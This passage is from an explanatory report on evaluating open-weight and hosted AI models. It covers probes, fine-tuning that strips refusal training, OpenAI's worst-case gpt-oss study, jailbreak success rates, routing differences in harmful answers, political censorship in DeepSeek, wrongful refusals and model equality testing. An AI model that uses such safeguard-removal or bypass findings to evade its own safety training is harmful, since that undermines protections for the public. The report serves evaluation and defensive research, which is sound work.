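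The set of companies also changed. The team scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four did badly. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025, so the newcomers lowered the mean by about eight points. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Zhipu did not respond, and Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

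Specific changes in what companies disclosed are better evidence of a decline, because they do not depend on how the team worded or counted its questions. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Neither company gave the equivalent information in 2025. Mistral's flagship model had open weights in 2024 but closed weights in 2025, which accounts for some of the fall in its score from 55 to 18.

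Stanford does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of the index as of early December 2026. Wan and colleagues expected the next edition to show developers disclosing more about their training data, because EU law now requires them to publish a summary of it.

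## Evaluating a model whose weights can be downloaded

Transparency scores depend on what companies choose to publish, but anyone who has a model's weights can test the model directly. Evaluators also have to consider that other people can download the same weights and modify them to produce a model the developer never tested.

### What an evaluator can do with the weights

If a university group downloads Heron and runs its own copy with nothing added, it avoids the versioning problem and most of the credit assignment problem. If the group also sets its software to always choose the most probable token, the same letter should produce the same summary almost every time.

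The group can read the probability of every possible next token. It can also inspect the activations, the intermediate numbers Heron calculates from the text to produce those probabilities. The group could train a probe on the activations to test whether they encode that a letter concerns a child, even if the summary never mentions age. It could then alter those numbers and see whether the summary changes, which would be better evidence than the probe's result that Heron uses the information.

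Outsiders cannot see Claude's activations, so they could not build a probe like the one Anthropic uses to detect hacking. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose operator provides activations.

Finally, the group can retrain Heron and measure what changes. A model that refuses a request may be unable to do the task or may have been trained to refuse, and further training can help show which.

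### A grammar test with two sentences

Probabilities can answer questions that a typed reply cannot. Consider these two sentences:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

To get a model's probability for a whole sentence, a researcher multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The first five words are the same here, so they cancel out. Suppose the model then gives "are" a probability of 6% and "is" 2%. It gives the remaining words, "on the table", 1% after "are" and 0.8% after "is". The ratio between the two sentences is

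(0.06 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.008) = 3.75

The model therefore assigns the grammatical sentence 3.75 times the probability of the other. In practice, researchers add log probabilities, because computers handle sums better than products of many tiny numbers. They repeat the test on many pairs and count how often the grammatical sentence gets the higher probability.

Someone who could see only the model's written output would have trouble running this test. If asked to continue "The keys to the cabinet", the model might write "were", which doesn't show whether it ranks "are" above "is". The tester could show it both sentences and ask which is correct, but that tests whether the model can answer questions about grammar. According to Michaelov and colleagues, larger and more heavily fine-tuned models have an advantage on such questions, so the test could overestimate commercial models in particular.

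Another of their examples concerns a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would be an unlikely choice but would work, unlike water. A model that has learned something about the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is "clothes". A tester could try to estimate both probabilities by asking a hosted service thousands of times and counting the answers. But if "leaves" has a probability of one in 100,000, it would probably not appear in a few thousand tries, and a service that uses top-p sampling would probably never produce it.

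The hospital could also use the model's probabilities to find doses that need checking. Suppose Heron writes "50 mg" in a summary after giving "50" a probability of 55% and "5" a probability of 40%. The summary would not show this uncertainty, but the hospital's software could flag the dose for a nurse to check. Asking Heron to state its confidence would be less reliable, because a model cannot read its own probabilities and its answer may not match them. The hospital would still have to use old letters to check how often Heron's high-probability doses were right.

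### The information restriction problem

Michaelov and colleagues describe an "information restriction problem" in which closed models do not provide the information researchers need to answer many questions reliably and efficiently. A researcher who receives only text has to let the model write an answer and then grade it. Grading introduces errors, because a program that looks for an exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and both AI and human graders have known biases. A researcher who has the weights can avoid grading by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two prepared sentences.

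Some APIs return log probabilities for the tokens they produce. These might be enough to flag the doubtful dose, but not to compare "leaves" with "water" if neither is among the most likely words. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has provided probabilities for tokens chosen by the user since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired.

They summarise their conclusions by research goal:

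| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if researchers can deal with versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if they can also deal with credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if they can also deal with information restriction | Yes |
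| Explain behaviour from internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also require training data or code |

The table presents closed models slightly more favorably than the paper's discussion, which also treats credit assignment and information restriction as obstacles to measuring a single model. Text may be enough to compute a simple accuracy score, but not to run a test like the one with the camper.

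For the first two goals, it does not matter how the system works. Michaelov and colleagues add that a closed model's score can serve as a high reference point for more open models, although that score may change.

They also accept closed models in studies of products that people use. A researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT changes people's opinions should test ChatGPT, since the filters and hidden prompt are part of what users encounter. Closed models are also acceptable in research into harm, because one documented case of a popular service giving dangerous advice matters even if nobody can say which component caused it.

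Michaelov and colleagues argue that a high reported score is not in itself a good reason to choose a closed model, because outsiders cannot properly verify the comparison behind it. This is their reply to the objection that the most capable models are closed, so researchers who avoid them will study weaker ones. Their advice is sound for someone studying how language models learn grammar, but it is less helpful to a government that needs to know how well the strongest available model can hack, since testing an open-weight substitute would not answer that question.

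### What others can turn a release into

Northfield could test the Heron checkpoint thoroughly and still miss the most harmful version, because someone else may create that version after the release. Filters and account checks run on an operator's machines and do not come with the weights. For instance, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so if Anthropic published Fable 5's weights, it would also be publishing Mythos 5's.

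Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights, so that safeguard is part of the download. But according to Tse and colleagues, further training can remove it, sometimes with only a small number of examples. One capable group can alter the model and publish the result for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. Fine-tuning on harmless data has also unintentionally eroded models' safety training, so if the hospital fine-tuned Heron on old letters, it would need to test the refusals again.

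Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to be a more durable defence. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. It is also incomplete, because a model may still be able to use dangerous information it never learned if a search tool supplies it.

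*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting releases addresses only part of the problem. It cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could reach only through OpenAI's API. Developers who sell fine-tuning should therefore also test fine-tuned versions of their models. The risks are not equal, though, because the operator of an API can inspect the training examples, filter the altered model's answers and shut it down, which nobody can do for copies of Llama 2.

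Since a release cannot be undone, the developer has to estimate the worst case beforehand. Testing a model as released gives only a lower bound on the harm it could do, and testing deliberately altered versions gives a closer estimate. Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before an open-weight release. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and one without them grows as models get larger.

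A developer can also delay releasing the weights while others test the model. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tried the model first, wider access through an API followed, and the weights came last. Such a delay gives a developer time to find problems while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

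### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of the ways malicious people could feasibly modify a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with the larger model.

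To evaluate its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. Acting as that attacker, OpenAI trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. It compared these versions with its closed model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

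The altered model almost never refused, and it lost little general ability. It did much better than the released model in biology, partly because it answered questions the released model refused. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline. Testing only the released model would have missed this ability.

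The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1.

Training the model for hacking made little difference. The original model never refused these tests, so Wallace and colleagues had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and misusing tools. All versions scored below o3 on the hacking challenges, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, and the company released it.

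The study is persuasive about what an attacker could have done in 2025, because OpenAI used its own best training methods. It is weaker evidence of a permanent limit on what attackers can do, because they can now combine the same weights with better tools and methods. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try restoring the material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and an outsider would need a similar budget to check it.

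The study relied partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. But they warn against considering marginal risk alone. If each of ten releases scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, no single increase looks large, but the tenth release scores 20 points above the starting level.

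The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 three weeks after its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers hacking and biology but does not include altered versions of the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved developing exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

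CAISI left the model's safety training intact, so it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit tasks, so the safety training probably had little effect on those results. In biology, refusals may have concealed some ability, and CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy. CAISI therefore learned less than OpenAI did about the worst case, although CAISI had no product of its own to release.

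### Government evaluators and their own machines

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using Zhipu's API or another host. It warns that tests through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Because it ran the model on its own servers, CAISI did not have to send private test questions to Zhipu.

CAISI chose to run the 8-bit weights rather than the 16-bit ones because Zhipu appeared to serve the 8-bit version to users. It then reproduced Zhipu's published scores on a graduate-level science test and a competition mathematics test to check that neither quantization nor a configuration error had harmed performance. This check is sensible, but it could miss a fault that appears only in long programming tasks.

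Evaluators who have the weights can also run tests that the developer did not choose. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. In DeepSeek's own results, the model performed at the level of American models released about two months earlier, while in CAISI's results it performed at the level of GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

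Evaluators who lack a model's weights may be unable to run all their tests. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, days before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of their hacking tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

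AISI values open weights as a dependable base that providers cannot change or withdraw. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders can use this lag to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI adds that it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

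Other governments are doing similar work. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. CAISI has also continued its work on open weights under a new name. NIST calls it CAISSI in recent notices, including one about GLM-5.3.

### Limits of testing the weights

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that researchers who lack the hardware or expertise to run a large model can rent access from a host. They think this solves the versioning problem, which seems too optimistic because hosts can change their endpoints. Two public research services, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, come closer to replacing a private copy by giving researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. Repeating a study like OpenAI's, which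 required extensive retraining, would still be expensive with either option.

An evaluator who has only the weights may also not know whether the training data contained the test. For example, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, five points behind Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, it scored 44%, 16 points behind Opus. The gap may be larger on PortBench because public problems leaked into DeepSeek's training data, or because the two tests involve different kinds of programming. Access to the training data would help settle the question.

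Scores can vary with the prompt, settings, hardware and software. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Zhipu recommends. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit development, the model scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in a joint assessment with AISI later that month. They did not explain the difference. It is small, but a developer could easily present a gain of that size as progress. Evaluators therefore need to publish the prompt, the settings, and details of the hardware and software along with the score.

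An evaluator also cannot learn from the weights how people use a model. AISI's simulated company network has no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company. The university group could measure how accurately Heron summarises sample letters without knowing what real hospitals send it or whether doctors check the results. The group also would not know what prompt and filters Quayside has added, so it would have to test Quayside's service to find out how they affect the summaries.

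## Evaluating a hosted service

The hospital has to test the whole served system, including the weights and the prompts, filters, settings and routing around them, to find out how well Quayside's service summarises letters. Because Quayside can change any of these, a result applies only to the route and dates tested. Li and colleagues would also specify the task, since a host may do well with short questions and badly with long documents.

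### Task success in the app and through the API

The most obvious measure of a service is the share of tasks it completes correctly with all its usual components turned on. Outsiders can measure this well because they can see and grade the answers. However, evaluators usually test through an API rather than the app most people use.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared chat websites with APIs for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to each chat website and to the closest matching API model, within seconds of each other. They ran every question five times between March and May 2026. The API scored higher for all seven systems, by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

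Some gaps were much larger. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the app than through the API. Rankings also differed between the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on that test by five points through the API but scored slightly lower than Haiku in the app.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the apps', but barely changed the gap in accuracy. Different sampling and reasoning settings did not explain the accuracy gap either. The apps may have been running different weights, but outsiders cannot check this.

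To make the comparison between API and app fair, the researchers turned off memory, web search and other tools. When they could not turn off search in Gemini, they told it not to search. The study is good evidence that an API score is a poor substitute for an app score. But most people leave these features on, and a search may supply a fact that the model lacks, so the study does not show that apps are worse in ordinary use.

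### Wrongful refusals

A service wrongly refuses a request when its operator's own rules allow an answer. Evaluators can measure how often this happens by sending requests that those rules clearly allow and counting the refusals. However, they often can't tell which component of the service caused a refusal.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about companies' annual reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" through Moonshot's own API, but answered all of them when the same requests went through another company's proxy to the same Moonshot backend. The refusals probably came from a check on the direct route.

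Across eight models from Chinese developers, 18 refusals remained in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%. The main trigger was a mention of Chinese political leaders in the text supplied with the question. References to the Hong Kong protests also triggered refusals, even in reports from companies outside China. An analyst who covers Hong Kong could therefore encounter refusals far more often than the average user.

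Refusals are harder to count when a service gives evasive answers. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through their websites and APIs. GPT-4o, used as a judge, labelled 18% of the answers from each website as moderated, compared with 9% from Gemini's API and 13% from ChatGPT's. A classifier trained for this task flagged 82% of the website answers and 58% of the API answers.

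The websites were stricter by both methods, but the two methods' rates are too far apart for either to be reliable. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on moderation less than half the time. Some of the statements were hateful or dangerous, so a cautious answer was not necessarily a mistake. The hospital could get a clearer result by submitting old letters that mention overdoses or self-harm, since its staff would know that every letter needed a summary.

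### Safeguards and the route to a model

To test safeguards, evaluators measure how often a service gives harmful answers to harmful requests, both when people ask directly and when they try to get around the safeguards. Outsiders can see the answers but not whether the operator flagged the account or would have closed it later.

NIST reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. A host could lower that rate for its own service by filtering requests before they reach R1-0528, so a hospital would still have to test the hosted service it planned to use.

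Two routes to a closed model can give very different results. In June 2026, a researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to the model listed as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, through both Google's own API and the router OpenRouter. The requests were sent at the same time with matching settings, and eleven AI models graded the answers. The median grader rated 57% of the answers through OpenRouter as harmful, compared with 12% through Google. All eleven graders gave OpenRouter the higher rate.

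As a check, the researcher sent both sets of requests through OpenRouter and got similar results, so the testing software probably did not cause the gap. In another test, two routes within OpenRouter reported the same dated version of the model, but by a simpler automatic count, the model complied with 27 of the 100 requests through one route and 2 through the other. The version label evidently did not identify everything that affected the answers.

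This was one person's test of one model name through one router. Each run sampled only one answer per request. Between the first two runs, 36 of the 100 outcomes through OpenRouter changed, although the total stayed at 57 by the automatic count. Within twelve days it had fallen to 19. The researcher could not tell whether the routes differed in their weights, their hidden instructions or something that OpenRouter passed on. The set-up was also artificial, so the percentages do not show how often ordinary users would get harmful answers.

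An app can have stronger or weaker safeguards than the matching API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o referred people to help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API. With GPT-5, the overall difference was smaller and was reversed, with more harmful behaviours in the app. An evaluator therefore cannot use the gap measured for one model to correct the API results of the next.

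### Reliability and speed

Evaluators measure how long a service takes to start answering, how fast it produces text, and how often it fails or cuts off an input. Outsiders can do this without the operator's help, though their network connection affects the timings.

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali et al., 2026) collected more than 700,000 answers from 15 models, querying the hosted models from up to 12 countries. DeepSeek's API took an average of 24.6 seconds per answer, with a standard deviation of 18 seconds, while Claude 3.5 Haiku took 4.4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2. DeepSeek's average from Turkey was nearly 50 seconds. The VPNs used for the connections may have added delays, but the other models did not slow down in the same way.

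Refusals also affect the measured speed of a service. Refusals and evasive answers took a median of 3.3 seconds, and other answers took 6.0. A service could therefore appear faster after its operator tightened a filter. The hospital should time only successful summaries and report the slowest times as well as the average, because a nurse may be waiting for the summary.

### Privacy

A privacy evaluation covers what data a service collects, who receives it and how long they keep it. Outsiders can observe the data leaving their own computers. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) decrypted the traffic between their browser and five Chinese chat services in March 2025. DeepSeek's and Kimi's websites sent usage data, including user and session identifiers, to an analytics service owned by a subsidiary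 of ByteDance, which operates a rival chatbot. Baidu's site sent the user's full question to a separate address used for its bot check.

Nobody outside a hosted service can see what happens to data after it arrives. The hospital could check whether its browser sent a letter to an unexpected company, but it would have to rely on Quayside or an auditor to find out whether Quayside deleted the letter on time.

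### Consistency across users and dates

A service that does well on average can still respond differently when given the same request again. Wang and colleagues found that two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the APIs and 94.8% of the time in the apps. All their accounts with a given provider had the same subscription, so people on other plans may get different results.

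Evaluators can also vary the user's location and language. In the study of up to 12 countries, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or hedged on more than half of the statements about German politics when the requests came from India, compared with about 35% from Germany and 29% from Brazil. Across all the models, the rate was 34% for statements in Zulu and 22% for those in Portuguese. A test that an English speaker runs from California may therefore be a poor guide to how the service behaves in South Africa.

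Only repeated tests can show changes over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built AI Watchman, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, to track refusals on more than 400 social issues. It tests GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 through OpenAI's API because ChatGPT itself has no API. The system can show when refusals through the API change, but ChatGPT's refusals may change on a different day or not at all.

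### Enforcement of the operator's rules

Evaluators can also check whether an operator applies its rules as written. This includes acting on violations, leaving permitted uses alone, explaining its decisions and hearing appeals. Outsiders can read the policies and see how the operator treats their own accounts.

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) compared the policies of generative AI tools with users' discussions on Reddit. The policies described moderation at length but usually did not explain how users could appeal. Users often complained about both the moderation and the support they received afterwards.

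User complaints show that a hosted service's filters sometimes fail, but not how often, because people rarely post about a filter that worked. Outsiders could estimate the failure rate by opening many accounts and breaking the rules on some of them, but the terms of service may forbid this. Otherwise they need the operator's records.

### Tracing behaviour to the model or the service

When a model's weights are public, an evaluator can send the same question to the app, the API and a private copy. If the private copy refuses, the weights are at least partly responsible. If it answers but the API refuses, the operator has probably added something to the API. If only the app refuses, the cause is probably in the app. The private copy must be the same checkpoint as the hosted model. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models trained on R1's answers, and testing one of those would not show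 what R1 does.

DeepSeek's treatment of political topics is the best-studied case. Lipphardt and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing one version of DeepSeek V3 both through the official API and on their own servers. Across all kinds of sensitive statements, the API gave evasive answers 26.8% of the time and the private copy 23.2%. Outright refusal rates were similar, at 3.5% for the API and 4% for the private copy. The abstract and conclusion of their paper, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, say the private copy was evasive more often, but the detailed results support the figures here.

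Most of the evasiveness thus came from the weights. The small average difference could be due to different default settings, especially since the study did not run each query several times. But on statements about religion in China, the API refused or hedged 41% of the time and the private copy about 24%, which suggests that DeepSeek had added something to the API for Chinese topics.

DeepSeek's chat website had its own filters. Ablove and colleagues asked it 80 sensitive questions in English and in two forms of written Chinese, five times each. It blocked 88 of the 240 question versions at least once, and 230 of the 1,200 attempts. Some blocks came before the model had begun to answer, and these were the same every time. Others came partway through an answer, and the traffic showed that the browser had often received a nearly complete answer from the model before a filter replaced it with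 an error message.

The API had a filter too. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the API sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer from R1.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) showed that R1's weights also contain political censorship, which persisted when people ran the model privately. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 questions that R1 censored and that three other models, two from OpenAI and one from Meta, did not treat as harmful. The collection cannot be used to estimate how often R1 censors political questions, because they kept only the ones that triggered censorship.

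In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government. It openly refused in only 2.7%, so an evaluator who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), other groups have since retrained R1 on factual answers, which reduced its political refusals without harming its reasoning ability. A host could offer one of those versions, but people using DeepSeek's own app would still get the original model and the filters.

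These studies used different questions and different DeepSeek models, so the differences between their percentages don't measure the effect of each layer. To measure that, someone would have to send the same questions to the app, the API and the matching weights on the same day. For a closed model, outsiders can compare only the app and the API, so they still can't tell whether a behavior comes from the weights or from the API.

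### Scores from a system that users do not get

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which differed from the version people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It also added the public version to the leaderboard, where it initially ranked 32nd.

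*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could privately test several versions of a model on the leaderboard and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions each receive a score with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release should gradually remove this inflation, but the company may already have advertised the score.

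Companies also received unequal amounts of data from the leaderboard. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the total and OpenAI 20.4%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that training on such data could improve results on ArenaHard, a related test, by up to 112% in relative terms. LMArena replied that its private testing policy was public and open to all developers, and that the 112% came from a test graded by an AI model, not from people's votes. The second point is a fair objection to applying the percentage to the leaderboard, but it does not answer the concern about selecting the best score.

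Index publishers now also have to decide how to score services that sometimes switch models. In its charts of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Mozilla notes that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were "scored as deployed systems with fallbacks". If a filter sends a question to the fallback model, that model's answer counts towards the service's score.

Suppose a model would get 80% of an index's biology questions right and its fallback would get 60%. If the filter diverts 40% of the questions, the service should score about

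0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72%

A customer who wants to use the service for biology should look at the 72% score, while someone studying the stronger model's abilities, including dangerous ones, needs the 80% score. Mozilla shows an open model two points behind Fable 5 on the index, but the gap between the models themselves could be larger if fallbacks lowered Fable 5's score, so an index should report how many answers came from the fallback.

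### Sending test questions to the operator

Evaluators have to send a hosted service the test questions. If the operator later trains on them, its next model may score well because it has seen the test. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Simone Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 255 papers that used OpenAI's models and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks to the company in the first year after ChatGPT's release. They based the estimate on OpenAI's data policy at the time, which allowed training on conversations from the chat app, so it does not show whether OpenAI trained on those examples.

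Evaluators now have better protection, because operators commonly promise not to train on business customers' data and some sign agreements not to retain it at all. Mozilla lists zero-retention terms among the advantages of closed services. But the operator still receives the questions, and outsiders cannot easily verify that it deleted them. An evaluator who uses a router needs similar terms from the company that runs it.

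Using another company's model to grade answers can also leak a test. Wang and colleagues, for example, used an OpenAI model to extract or grade answers from Claude and Gemini as well as ChatGPT. A hospital that had negotiated an agreement that Quayside would not retain its letters could lose much of that protection by sending the same letters to another company's model for grading.

To detect leaks, evaluators can hold back some questions for later rounds. If a service's score on the old questions rises from 70% to 85% but it scores only 70% on new questions of similar difficulty, the old questions have probably leaked. For open-weight models, the safest option is for evaluators to run the private questions on their own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and test the hosted versions with less sensitive questions.

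### What an evaluation report should record

Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmark reports state the access route and deployment conditions. Readers also need to know how the evaluator treated blocks, errors and fallbacks. The table shows what the hospital might record after testing Quayside's service.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Operator and route | Quayside's API, called directly |
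| Model and version | Requested "Heron"; the service returned no version number |
| Dates | 3 to 5 November 2026, during office hours |
| Account, location and language | Paid business account, Luxembourg, letters in French |
| Prompt, tools and settings | Full text of the hospital's prompt; no tools; default sampling |
| Questions and repeats | 400 old letters without names, five times each |
| Blocks, errors and fallbacks | 31 blocks and 12 timeouts, all counted as failures; no fallback reported |
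| Grading | Two nurses, who agreed on 94% of summaries; a doctor settled the rest |
| Data terms | No retention and no training |
| Result | 1,860 of 2,000 summaries acceptable, or 93%, give or take about 2.5 points |

If the hospital had left out the blocks and timeouts, its result would have been 1,860 out of 1,957, or 95%. Both figures are correct, but staff who need a summary of every letter should use 93%. The margin of error is based on the 400 letters because the five summaries of each letter are not independent tests. The hospital should also keep the summaries so that anyone who disagrees with the nurses' grades can regrade them.

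The hospital could rerun 50 of the letters every week to check whether the result still holds. A drop from 93% to 75% would be a good reason to repeat the full test, but a drop to 90% could easily be chance.

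## Testing from outside which model a service is running

The hospital's test of Quayside's service measured how good the summaries were, not whether Heron generated them. To check that, the hospital can run its own copy of Heron, since Northfield publishes the weights, and compare the copy's answers with Quayside's. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, so the comparison is most useful when many companies host the same downloadable model.

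### One model at many hosts

A model name such as DeepSeek-V3.2 only partly describes what a customer is buying. Li and colleagues define a hosted service by its model, host and time of measurement, as well as the request formats it accepts, the longest input it allows, its price, its speed and its reliability. They measured how these varied between hosts in the last three months of 2025.

Prices varied least. For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price. Speed varied much more, and the developer's own service was not always the fastest. Some hosts also set lower limits on input length, so a patient's file might be too long for Quayside's version of Heron.

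Hosts also reported errors differently. Some returned the code for success with an empty reply or an error message inside it, so the hospital's software might file a blank page as a finished summary. Some hosts handled more than a million requests and responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of them, while others with less traffic were slow on nearly 5%. Li and colleagues did not publish their threshold for "slow" or how often each kind of error occurred, so outsiders can't fully check these results. They also acknowledge a potential conflict of interest, because AI Ping benefits if customers believe that the choice of host matters.

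The study is good evidence that hosts differ as services, but it doesn't show which weights each host was running. Li and colleagues make no claim about the weights, and they note that a host may have quantized, fine-tuned or replaced the model it names.

### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a comparison of two samples. An auditor sends the same prompts to a private copy of the model and to the service, with the same sampling settings, and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The auditor needs many answers because the model samples its tokens at random.

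The test uses a kernel, a function k that measures how alike two answers are. The difference between the two distributions is then the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are independent answers from the reference copy, y and y′ are independent answers from the service, and E is the average over many such pairs. The formula adds the average similarity within each set of answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the service and the reference copy have the same distribution of answers, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

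Suppose a prompt allows only the answers A and B. The reference copy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the service gives each with probability 0.5. Let the kernel be 1 if two answers are equal and 0 otherwise.

- Two reference answers are equal with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Two answers from the service are equal with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.
- One answer from each is equal with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

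The squared MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

Longer answers are rarely identical, so Gao and colleagues use a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If each word is one token, "The patient takes 50 mg daily" and "The patient takes 5 mg daily" match in five of six positions.

Two samples from the same model will differ a little, so the auditor must estimate how large a difference chance could produce. In a permutation test, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the MMD. After repeating this perhaps 1,000 times, the auditor counts how many of the random splits gave an MMD at least as large as the original. If fewer than 5% did, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

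In the toy case, ten answers from each side would not be enough. If the reference copy gives eight As and two Bs, and the service gives five of each, about 35% of shuffles would produce a split at least that uneven. With 100 answers from each side in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would. A real audit can use fewer answers per prompt because it combines many prompts and tokens.

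A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, so it would miss a typical change of this kind nearly a quarter of the time. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but that matters less because hosts commonly run models at 16 bits.

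### The audit of Llama hosts

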